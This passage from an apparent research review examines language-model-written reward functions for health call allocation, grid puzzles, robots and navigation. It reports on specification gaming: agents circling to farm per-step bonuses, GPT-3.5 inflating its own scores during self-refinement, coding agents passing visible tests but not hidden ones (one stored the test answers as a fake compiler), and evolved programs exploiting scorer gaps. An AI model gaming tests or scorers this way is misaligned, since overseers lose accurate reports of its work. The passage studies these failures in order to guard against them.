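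The gains also depend on defining the groups narrowly. The sum for the utilitarian rule with simulation scores falls from 21.5 to 10.6 when "low" and "high" cover two brackets, and to −3.4 when they cover three. Mothers in the second and third lowest income brackets are poor by most standards, and some of the calls that helped the poorest would apparently have gone to them otherwise. Verma and colleagues point out that the methods keep roughly the same order under the wider definitions, but a planner who meant the three-bracket group would have done slightly better by setting no priority.

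### Asking for no side effects

A priority can also affect groups that the instruction doesn't mention. In one run, the instruction was to favour low-income mothers. They listened more, as intended, but highly educated mothers listened less, because mothers with more education tend to have higher incomes. The planner would have had no reason to check results by education.

Verma and colleagues therefore added a request not to shift the distribution of any feature the instruction doesn't mention. They tested this on six single priorities and the 12 composite ones, using a utilitarian rule with simulation scores.

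| Who made the final choice | Instruction | Gain for named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Priorities only | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Gemini Pro | Priorities and no side effects | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Fixed rule | Priorities only | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Fixed rule | Priorities and no side effects | 15.4 | 0.099 |

When Gemini Pro had to respect both requests, the gain for the named groups disappeared, and the unintended shift hardly changed (0.302 versus 0.276, a difference of about one standard error). Losing the gain therefore did almost nothing to protect other mothers. The fixed rule cut the shift by about two-thirds and kept the gain.

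This is strong evidence against using Gemini Pro to judge its own candidates when there are several goals, but weaker evidence about why it failed. The rule chose from all 20 functions, while Gemini Pro made its final choice from the last four. The printed selection prompt also lists results for each candidate but not for the equal-weight policy. If the longer instruction used the same format, the model had no baseline for measuring a shift. A fairer test would give the model the baseline and all 20 functions.

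The rise from 13.1 to 15.4 is also odd. Adding a goal can't improve the result for the original goals if the candidate pool is the same and the scores measure what the evaluation measures. Either the longer instruction led to different candidates, the scores didn't fully match the evaluation, or the rise was due to chance.

The companion test, which asked for high total listening instead, gave results closer to what one would expect. The rule's gain for the named groups fell from 13.1 to 8.9, and the loss in total listening shrank from 5.4% to 3.9%. Under Gemini Pro's choices, the loss was 6.2% without the extra request and 5.7% with it.

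*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies another weakness in such judges. When a language model scores responses that affect several parties, the implicit weight it gives each party can change from one response to the next. It might judge one reward function mainly by what older mothers gain and the next mainly by what everyone else loses. The paper's remedy is to choose one set of weights before scoring anything, which removes this inconsistency even if the weights are only approximately right.

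### VORTEX: a small bonus on the old reward

Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, object to writing a new reward function at all. An organisation's existing reward may reflect years of work, and a new one comes with no assurance that the programme will still do its original job. VORTEX keeps the old reward and adds a bonus or penalty, which depends on the mother's features and applies only when she gets a call. (The formula in the main text omits this last condition. Without it, every mother would earn her bonus every week regardless of the calls, and the bonus would change nothing. The prompt and the appendix include it.)

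A bonus of b for each call to a mother raises her Whittle index by exactly b, because it offsets that much of the reward for not calling her. If favoured mothers get +0.02 and others −0.02, a call can move only between women whose indices are within 0.04 of each other. In the VORTEX simulation, an engaged week is worth 0.6 more than an unengaged one, so each moved call loses at most about one-fifteenth of an engaged week, as measured by the index. Like a low weight ratio, a small bonus limits the loss from each moved call but not the number of calls that move.

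The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, revises the bonuses after each run:

1. It reads the preference and writes six numbers, one each for high and low income, education and age.
2. The existing solver finds a policy for the old reward plus the bonuses, and the system simulates it.
3. The system compares the run with the previous one and describes in words how the total reward and the favoured group's share of calls have changed, with advice for the next attempt.
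4. The system adds this text to the prompt, and the model writes six new numbers.

Xiong and Tambe tested this on 800 simulated mothers, in eight equal groups defined by income, education and age. The programme could call 400 of them a week, so calls were far less scarce than at ARMMAN. Low-income mothers were half the population but got 22% of the calls under the original reward. When the preference was to "slightly prefer" them, their share rose to 75%. High-income mothers had received 78% before, so the policy almost swapped the two groups' shares.

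The prompt specified what "slightly" meant, with instructions to raise the group's share "towards a 50% target" and to keep the bonuses small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02. The result still overshot the target by 25 points.

Bonuses in that range don't easily explain the result. Without discounting, the published transition probabilities give an older, highly educated mother who is not engaged an index of 0.55 if her income is high and 0.41 if it is low. A combined bonus of 0.04 can't close that gap. Across all eight groups, the same calculation gives low-income mothers at most half of the calls. So the bonuses were probably larger than the prompt suggested, or the solver used a planning horizon of only a week or two, over which the income groups differ much less. Xiong and Tambe do not publish the bonuses that produced the 75%.

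One printed log covers a preference for older mothers. With a bonus of +0.02 for older mothers and −0.01 for younger ones, the older mothers' share rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, and the total reward fell by less than 1%. The feedback in the log noted that the programme had met the 50% target, but then recommended a larger bonus "to reach 50% coverage". That recommendation was wrong, since the target had already been met, and the model rightly kept the same bonuses in the next run. The share was then 54.0% and the total reward fell by another 14 points, which must be random variation, since nothing had changed.

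Over five rounds, the Decision-Language Model's results varied widely, and the favoured group's share was highest when total reward collapsed. VORTEX's results were much steadier, probably in large part because it keeps the old reward. But its prompt also included a baseline and a numerical target, which Behari and colleagues' prompt does not.

### What the convergence theorem needs

Xiong and Tambe also prove that VORTEX converges to a point on the Pareto front between total reward and the preference. The proof treats the revisions as a standard optimisation method:

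Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ + ηₖ gₖ

Here Rₖ is the set of bonuses in round k, and gₖ is a noisy estimate of the gradient, the direction that improves the balance fastest. The step size ηₖ shrinks over time, but not too quickly. If the errors in gₖ average out to zero, the bonuses settle where no small change would improve the balance.

The crucial assumption is that verbal feedback provides such an estimate. Advice to increase a bonus after the target has been met is not a random error around the right direction, and the log contains the same advice two rounds in a row. The theorem also requires a single implicit weight throughout. The model may be following one that calls for more than 50%, but the bonuses are poor evidence of this because almost any sequence of them fits some implicit weight. Nothing in the system makes the steps shrink, either, because the model writes six new numbers each time.

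Even perfect feedback would provide little gradient for adjusting the bonuses. With eight groups and two states, the call list depends only on the order of 16 indices. A small change in a bonus does nothing until two indices change places, and then many calls move at once. The bonuses can therefore settle far from a good balance. The theorem also assumes that the solver finds the best policy, which is computationally infeasible for large restless bandits.

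The theorem also relies on the claim that a policy is on the Pareto front if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the two goals. This requires the set of achievable results to be convex, meaning that every mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. Suppose the only policies give the two goals scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two dominates (4, 4), but no weighted sum selects it, because with weights w and 1 − w, one of the first two always scores at least 5 and (4, 4) scores 4. The proof that the stopping point is on the front assumes that the set of achievable results is convex, but the theorem's list of assumptions includes convexity only for the measure of how far the calls are from the preference.

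Tossing a coin between the first two policies restores convexity, since it gives each goal 5 on average. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds that randomised decisions improve the available trade-offs only when the front has this kind of dent. But a coin toss may not satisfy a planner, because each year one of the goals gets nothing. The Nash and egalitarian rules would pick (4, 4) directly, which is a reason to have them available.

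### Who should choose the rule

Nobody can foresee every trade-off a programme will face, a point *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes about anyone who delegates an allocation to a model. This is the best reason to let the model do the balancing. A health worker who writes "favour older mothers, but not if it badly hurts the others" gives useful information that choosing among three formulas would leave out. Xiong and Tambe similarly argue that managers express priorities in words and find it a burden to set numerical weights.

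The instruction can also state how to balance the priorities. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, recommends that prompts describe in plain language how much each kind of error matters. Capable models ranked the patients well, and their decisions responded to the stated priorities, though not always precisely. Weakness in reading outcomes, which limited Gemini Pro, may therefore matter less with current models.

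But the triage study also finds that when an instruction leaves the trade-off open, the model applies one by default. The planner may never learn what that trade-off is. The study recommends that the system ask the planner or openly state the default it uses.

The trade-off a model applies can also depend on how someone asks. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had four models divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one problem, 32.6% of human participants chose the division that left everyone equally well off. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. But when given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time. These models are now old, but a model that first writes candidates and then chooses among them may similarly apply a different standard at each step.

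Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, compared models with fixed rules. Twenty models assigned tasks to 12 smaller models and were scored on efficiency multiplied by equality. The best model scored 30.1, compared with 36.5 for a rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks so far and 31.2 for one that favoured the most efficient recipients. Random assignment scored 27.6, better than 15 of the 20 models. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality made their assignments more equal but less efficient.

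The comparison counts less against the models than it seems to, because they did not know they would be scored by that product, and another formula would rank them differently. A third fixed rule, meant as a compromise between efficiency and equality, scored 17.0, below every model. An explicit rule can easily be bad, but it has the advantage that the programme can find this out, because the rule stays the same across cases and anyone can read it.

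Someone still has to choose the rule, and few planners will have a view on the right value of p. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, propose offering a small portfolio of policies, with at least one close to the best for every p. On a version of the ARMMAN problem, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible welfare for every p they checked, and a portfolio of two achieved 98%. In a simulated taxi service, one policy guaranteed only 66%. So the choice of p may matter little for ARMMAN, although policies with similar welfare can still favour people of different ages and levels of education. The planner can compare those differences without knowing what p is.

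A threshold may be easier to explain than any of these formulas. In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, by Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, the user of a computer system sets minimum requirements and ranks performance measures by importance. Their method discards reward functions that violate the requirements too often, then compares the rest using the user's ranking. They tested it only on balancing a pole and tuning a database, where it met the requirements more often than Eureka did. In a call programme, the requirement could be that no group loses more than 5% of its listening, and the stated priorities would determine the choice among the remaining functions.

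The evidence favours having the model write the candidates, a simulation measure how each one affects every group, and a person set the rule before seeing which candidate wins. This doesn't remove the model's influence, because in the Social Choice Language Model the score for "older" still comes from a reward function that Gemini Pro wrote. A threshold also protects only the groups in the data. Without data on caste, for example, no such rule could detect that a priority had moved calls away from a particular caste.

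## Failures that recur across tasks

A generated reward can fail because the model misinterprets the instruction, the code doesn't correctly implement the model's interpretation, the trained policy earns reward through unwanted behavior, or the system evaluates the result badly. Reflection works best when a training run exposes the fault. When the evaluation is wrong, reflection can make the reward worse, because every revision is then made to satisfy the wrong criterion.

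### Reading the sentence

Training usually doesn't reveal that a language model has misread an instruction, because it can show whether a policy collects the reward but not whether the reward matches the instruction. In the health simulation, Gemini Pro picked the wrong age or income brackets and turned "slightly" into ratios as high as 141, and all of those reward functions ran normally. The Text2Reward robot learned its reward well but lay down the wrong way up.

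Reflection therefore leaves most misreadings in place. It can correct one if the feedback happens to show the disputed group, as when Gemini Pro chose the function for "the oldest" that left out women in their thirties. It can also damage a good function. In the robot task, the correction came from a person looking at the robot.

Misreadings are less common in robotics and puzzles, where an instruction like "open the door" has one obvious meaning. They occur when an instruction involves a trade-off. For example, Gemini 3's traffic reward got the balance between speed and safe distances wrong.

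### Writing the code

In MiniGrid, the set of grid puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, every action is a number. Action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only a short summary of the interface, it sometimes mixed up these numbers or tried to read data fields that didn't exist.

These errors largely disappeared when the prompt listed every action and every field. All the first and final functions from Haiku, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then passed an automatic check for syntax, unknown fields and invalid action numbers. However, the check doesn't catch valid numbers that refer to the wrong thing. A function meant to reward moving forward would pass if it rewarded action 1, even though action 1 means something else. In the health task, writing feature 10 instead of feature 11 shifts the bonus to women ten years younger without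 causing an error.

Error messages let a model repair code that won't run, but each revision can also introduce new errors. DeepSeek produced 80 acceptable functions and 29 rejected attempts at a revision. The system could not find a function in 14 of the rejected replies, and 11 imported outside code, which the prompt had forbidden. The checks caught all of these failures before training, so they did little harm.

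A fuller description isn't always better, either. Wang and colleagues removed one field, a running commentary with phrases such as "opened door", from both the prompt and the puzzle. The success rate barely changed on DoorKey-8×8 but rose from 55% to 87% on KeyCorridor over five runs. They suggest the commentary had led Haiku to write overly specific rules. Results on KeyCorridor vary so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance.

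### Optimising the reward

Reward flooding is the clearest case of training exploiting a reward. On DoorKey-8×8, one generated function added 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a bonus of 0.02 at every step of a long episode is worth almost

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 points

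The puzzle itself gives at most 1 point for reaching the goal, and reaching it ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more bonuses. A bonus that the agent can collect only once avoids the problem. Shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) also avoids it, because the bonuses almost cancel out when the agent walks in a circle.

Reflection repairs flooding well. In another run on the same puzzle, Haiku's first function gave 0.2 points for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, apparently only while the door was shut, so an agent could earn as much by waiting 25 steps as by opening the door. After a short training run, the success rate was 29%. Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key, and the rate rose to 67% and then 78% over the next two rounds. The final function reached 99% after full training.

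The automatic warnings could not have prompted the first repair. The warning about flooding appears only when success is below 20%, and the warning about weak bonuses only when it is below 10%, but success was 29%. Haiku did have the training figures and the fixed list of common mistakes, which begins with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

The opposite fault is a bonus too weak to guide learning. Wang and colleagues saw it only rarely and found it hard to tell apart from ordinary training failure. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives clearer examples, from rewards that Claude wrote for simulated walking robots. For a four-legged robot, the positive terms were

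2.0 × speed × heading × upright + 0.8 × upright + 0.5 × heading + 0.4 × height

The function also subtracted 0.3 times the sideways speed, 0.5 times the vertical speed, and larger penalties for crouching too low or ending the episode early.

If heading, upright and height each run from 0 to 1, a robot that stands still earns 1.7 points per step. If it tries to walk and reaches a forward speed of 0.3, but heading and upright drop to 0.8 and it wobbles sideways and vertically at 0.2, it earns 1.66, less than it would for standing still. If the speed term were just 2.0 × speed, the same step would earn 1.88. *LLMs as MDP Designers* contrasts this design with a successful reward that kept forward speed as a separate term, but it offers the weak speed signal only as a possible explanation for the failure.

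It isn't clear whether reflection repairs weak bonuses. When Wang and colleagues removed the warning about weak bonuses, the success rate fell from 93% to 64% on DoorKey-8×8 but rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor. Each figure comes from three runs. The warning also appears only when total reward is low, so it wouldn't catch a robot that collects 1.7 points per step for standing still.

### People make the same mistakes

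The survey in which 92% of practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which studies what can go wrong when they do. In its experiment, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

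Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task on every map. One of these rewards, an example of reward flooding by a human designer, gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Drinking earns 0.3 points at every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. On a nine-step walk, the chance of avoiding thirst is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

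Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the four situations from best to worst, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Many of the faulty rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

Trial and error also led people to overfit the reward to one training set-up. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on the easier maps. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some of the fifteen may have chosen badly rather than overfit, since the test did not account for the algorithm and settings each person had used.

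A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that a reward function that is excellent under one training setting may be poor under another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did the task after training on them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

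Having a language model write reward functions, training on each with one algorithm and keeping the best is also trial and error. Liu and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their robot system, MLREF. They chose reward functions after short training runs of 3,000 epochs, then tested them in long runs of 20,000. On three tasks, the full system's best function in the short runs was also its best in the long ones. Versions without reflection or another component often chose functions that did well in the short runs but worse in the long ones.

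Removing reflection cut MLREF's average performance on those tasks to 53% of the full system's, so reflection may prevent overfitting as well as cause it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the health rewards still work with a different solver.

### False alarms

Feedback can mislead a model that would have done better without it. Wang and colleagues' warning about reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task) appears when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. That combination is suspicious in a puzzle, but HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no finish line, so its recorded success rate is always zero, while its total reward is around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

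The harm is harder to see in the final scores. HalfCheetah scored 2,040 with this feedback and 2,190 with a one-shot reward, a difference well within the variation between runs. Hopper, the one-legged robot, scored 525 with the false alarms and 485 with a one-shot reward. But it scored 882 when trained on its standard reward for as many episodes as the whole refinement process used. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with a check on whether reward was rising or falling. This ended the false alarms but brought no clear improvement for either robot.

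They also suspect false alarms in the puzzles. Removing the warning about reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% in three runs, and they advise others to turn it off or raise its threshold when training shows progress. The evidence for this is weak:

- Removing the warning about weak bonuses also gave 100%.
- Removing a third warning, which could never appear in training runs of this length, gave 18%.
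- Raising the reward threshold, which should cause fewer false alarms, gave 48%, while lowering it gave 74%.

The unchanged system averaged from 35% to 87% on KeyCorridor in different sets of runs. If it succeeds completely in about two runs out of three, three complete successes in a row will happen about 30% of the time. The result for locomotion is more convincing because the cause is clear from the rule.

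False alarms also occur outside robotics. VORTEX recommended a larger bonus after the programme had already met its target. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow the recommendation, so a capable model can sometimes avoid acting on bad feedback. Designers can't count on this, especially when warnings are written in capital letters, as Haiku's were.

### What the score leaves out

Feedback can be accurate but cover only part of the goal. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car that learned to steer through curves. GPT-5.2 read summaries of its driving and revised the reward. The first revision improved some measures of steering but reduced the car's overall progress, so the scale of the reward and its penalties needed further changes.

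*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a trade-off of this kind in robots moving through crowds. The study had a language model evolve rewards in three stages and compared the results with a hand-written reward and two earlier automatic methods. All the robots used the same type of policy network and the same training method. "Intrusion" is the share of time a robot spends in places where people are about to walk.

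| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

These results partly contradict a pessimistic view of reflection. Two of the three automatic methods beat the hand-written reward on both success and collisions, even though the language model was gpt-oss-120B, an open model much weaker than the best models of 2026. But all three made the robots intrude on people much more often than the hand-written reward did. EvoNav's robots also took shorter paths, and their average closest distance to a person was slightly smaller. Zhao and colleagues describe an example in which the robot keeps well away from a crowd, but the averages don't suggest that it usually does.

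The ranking rule in EvoNav's first stage helps explain this. It puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions, and leaves out intrusion. The rule thus omits the people a robot crowds, much as a planner's instruction can omit some mothers. The later stages give the model several measures and let it rewrite the code, yet intrusion remained high. In the last stage, reflection shifted the trade-off without removing it, cutting collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but raising the share of runs that timed out from 1.4% to 2.3%.

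### How selection amplifies a flaw

A flaw in a scorer does more damage as a system tries more candidates, because the system keeps whatever scores highest. Oved and colleagues found an example when they checked the winning programs in their study of evolutionary search. The search loop resembles the ones that refine reward functions, although these programs were not reward functions.

One task was to schedule 300 database transactions. The top program scored 5.06 times as high as the baseline of independent attempts, but it scheduled only 3 of the transactions. The scorer did not check that all 300 were included. With such programs excluded, the ratio fell to 1.02.

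Only 3 of 120 runs ended with a program like this as their best. But if each run has a 2.5% chance of finding the trick, the chance that at least one of 40 runs finds it is

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ = 0.64

and the highest score will then probably belong to the trick. It also spreads within a run, because the model keeps editing the best programs so far. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

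Two other scorers had similar gaps. One calculated the price of a data transfer from figures the program itself supplied, so a program could make an expensive plan look cheap. Another accepted a server that answered 2% of requests, and 22 of 120 runs ended with such a program. Oved and colleagues excluded these using a record of how many requests had succeeded. Two geometry tasks had scorers that checked the whole answer, and none of their 240 runs ended with an exploit.

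When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked placed every transaction, even though the scorer had the same gap. Finding no exploit with one model is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to use with another.

This complicates the advice to keep the best function from every round, though a robot control result shows its value. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Eureka's results on a ball-catching task fell sharply after a strong first round, yet its final function still scored 0.718, against 0.644 for MLREF, which had improved more steadily. But when the scorer has a flaw that a function can exploit, keeping the best-scoring function can preserve the exploit. Behari and colleagues' outcome reports have such a flaw, because a group's share of the engaged weeks rises if everyone else listens less.

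### When the model is its own judge

Reflection is most prone to this problem when the same model writes and judges. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays. One copy of the model scored each essay and suggested changes, another rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. People with a background in the humanities then scored every version using the same criteria.

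The model's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from having a model as judge. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they thought depth, detail and style leveled off or got worse. A request for a "slight" priority is more like style than punctuation, because there is no fixed rule to check it against.

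The inflation was clear when the writer and judge had the same number of earlier rounds in context. When one had more than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was no longer statistically significant, though with so few essays the test may have missed a real gap. Both models are long out of date, but GPT-4 showed less inflation than GPT-3.5, and human scores for its later essays did improve.

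Work from 2026 suggests that better models reduce the underlying problem but don't remove it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked, while a hidden set tested the same features in realistic combinations. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test checked both in one query.

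Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three ways of organising the search. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, the gap was largest when the search always kept the version with the best visible score.

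SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that builds each feature properly but fails to connect them has done incomplete work, without necessarily exploiting the tests. Some cases were exploits, though, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. For a planner, the cause matters less than the result, because the score that guided the revisions was too high in both cases.

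A hidden check would help in reward design too. Gemini Pro could choose a reward using one sample of mothers, and the programme could then test the choice on another sample with measures the model had never seen, such as total listening or the losses of groups outside the instruction. This would catch overfitting and some side effects, but not a misreading of "slightly", because the planner would still have to specify what result the word means.

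The table sets these failures against the types of task. A dash means only that the studies described here report no clear case.

| Failure | Health allocation | Grid worlds | Robot control | Navigation and driving | Systems tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Wrong brackets; 21 to 1 for "slightly" | – | Robot lies down the wrong way up | Traffic reward misjudges speed against distance | – |
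| Code differs from intention | "Youngest" bonus for a phone problem; conditions that cancel out | Wrong action numbers, missing fields | Penalty that shrinks as speed rises | – | – |
| Reward flooding | Prompt forbids rewards that ignore listening | Agent walks in circles | – | – | – |
| Bonus too weak | Low ratio may move no calls | Rare | Posture scores shrink the reward for speed | – | – |
| Overfitting to the training set-up | Untested with other solvers | Reward rankings change with the settings | Good in short training, worse in long | – | – |
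| Misleading feedback | Advice to raise a bonus after the target was met | Suspected, but runs too few | Hacking alarm in every round | – | – |
| Gains on one measure, losses on another | Groups outside the instruction lose calls | – | – | Fewer collisions, more intrusion; better steering, less progress | – |
| Exploited scorer | Shares can rise because others listen less | – | – | – | 3 of 300 transactions placed |
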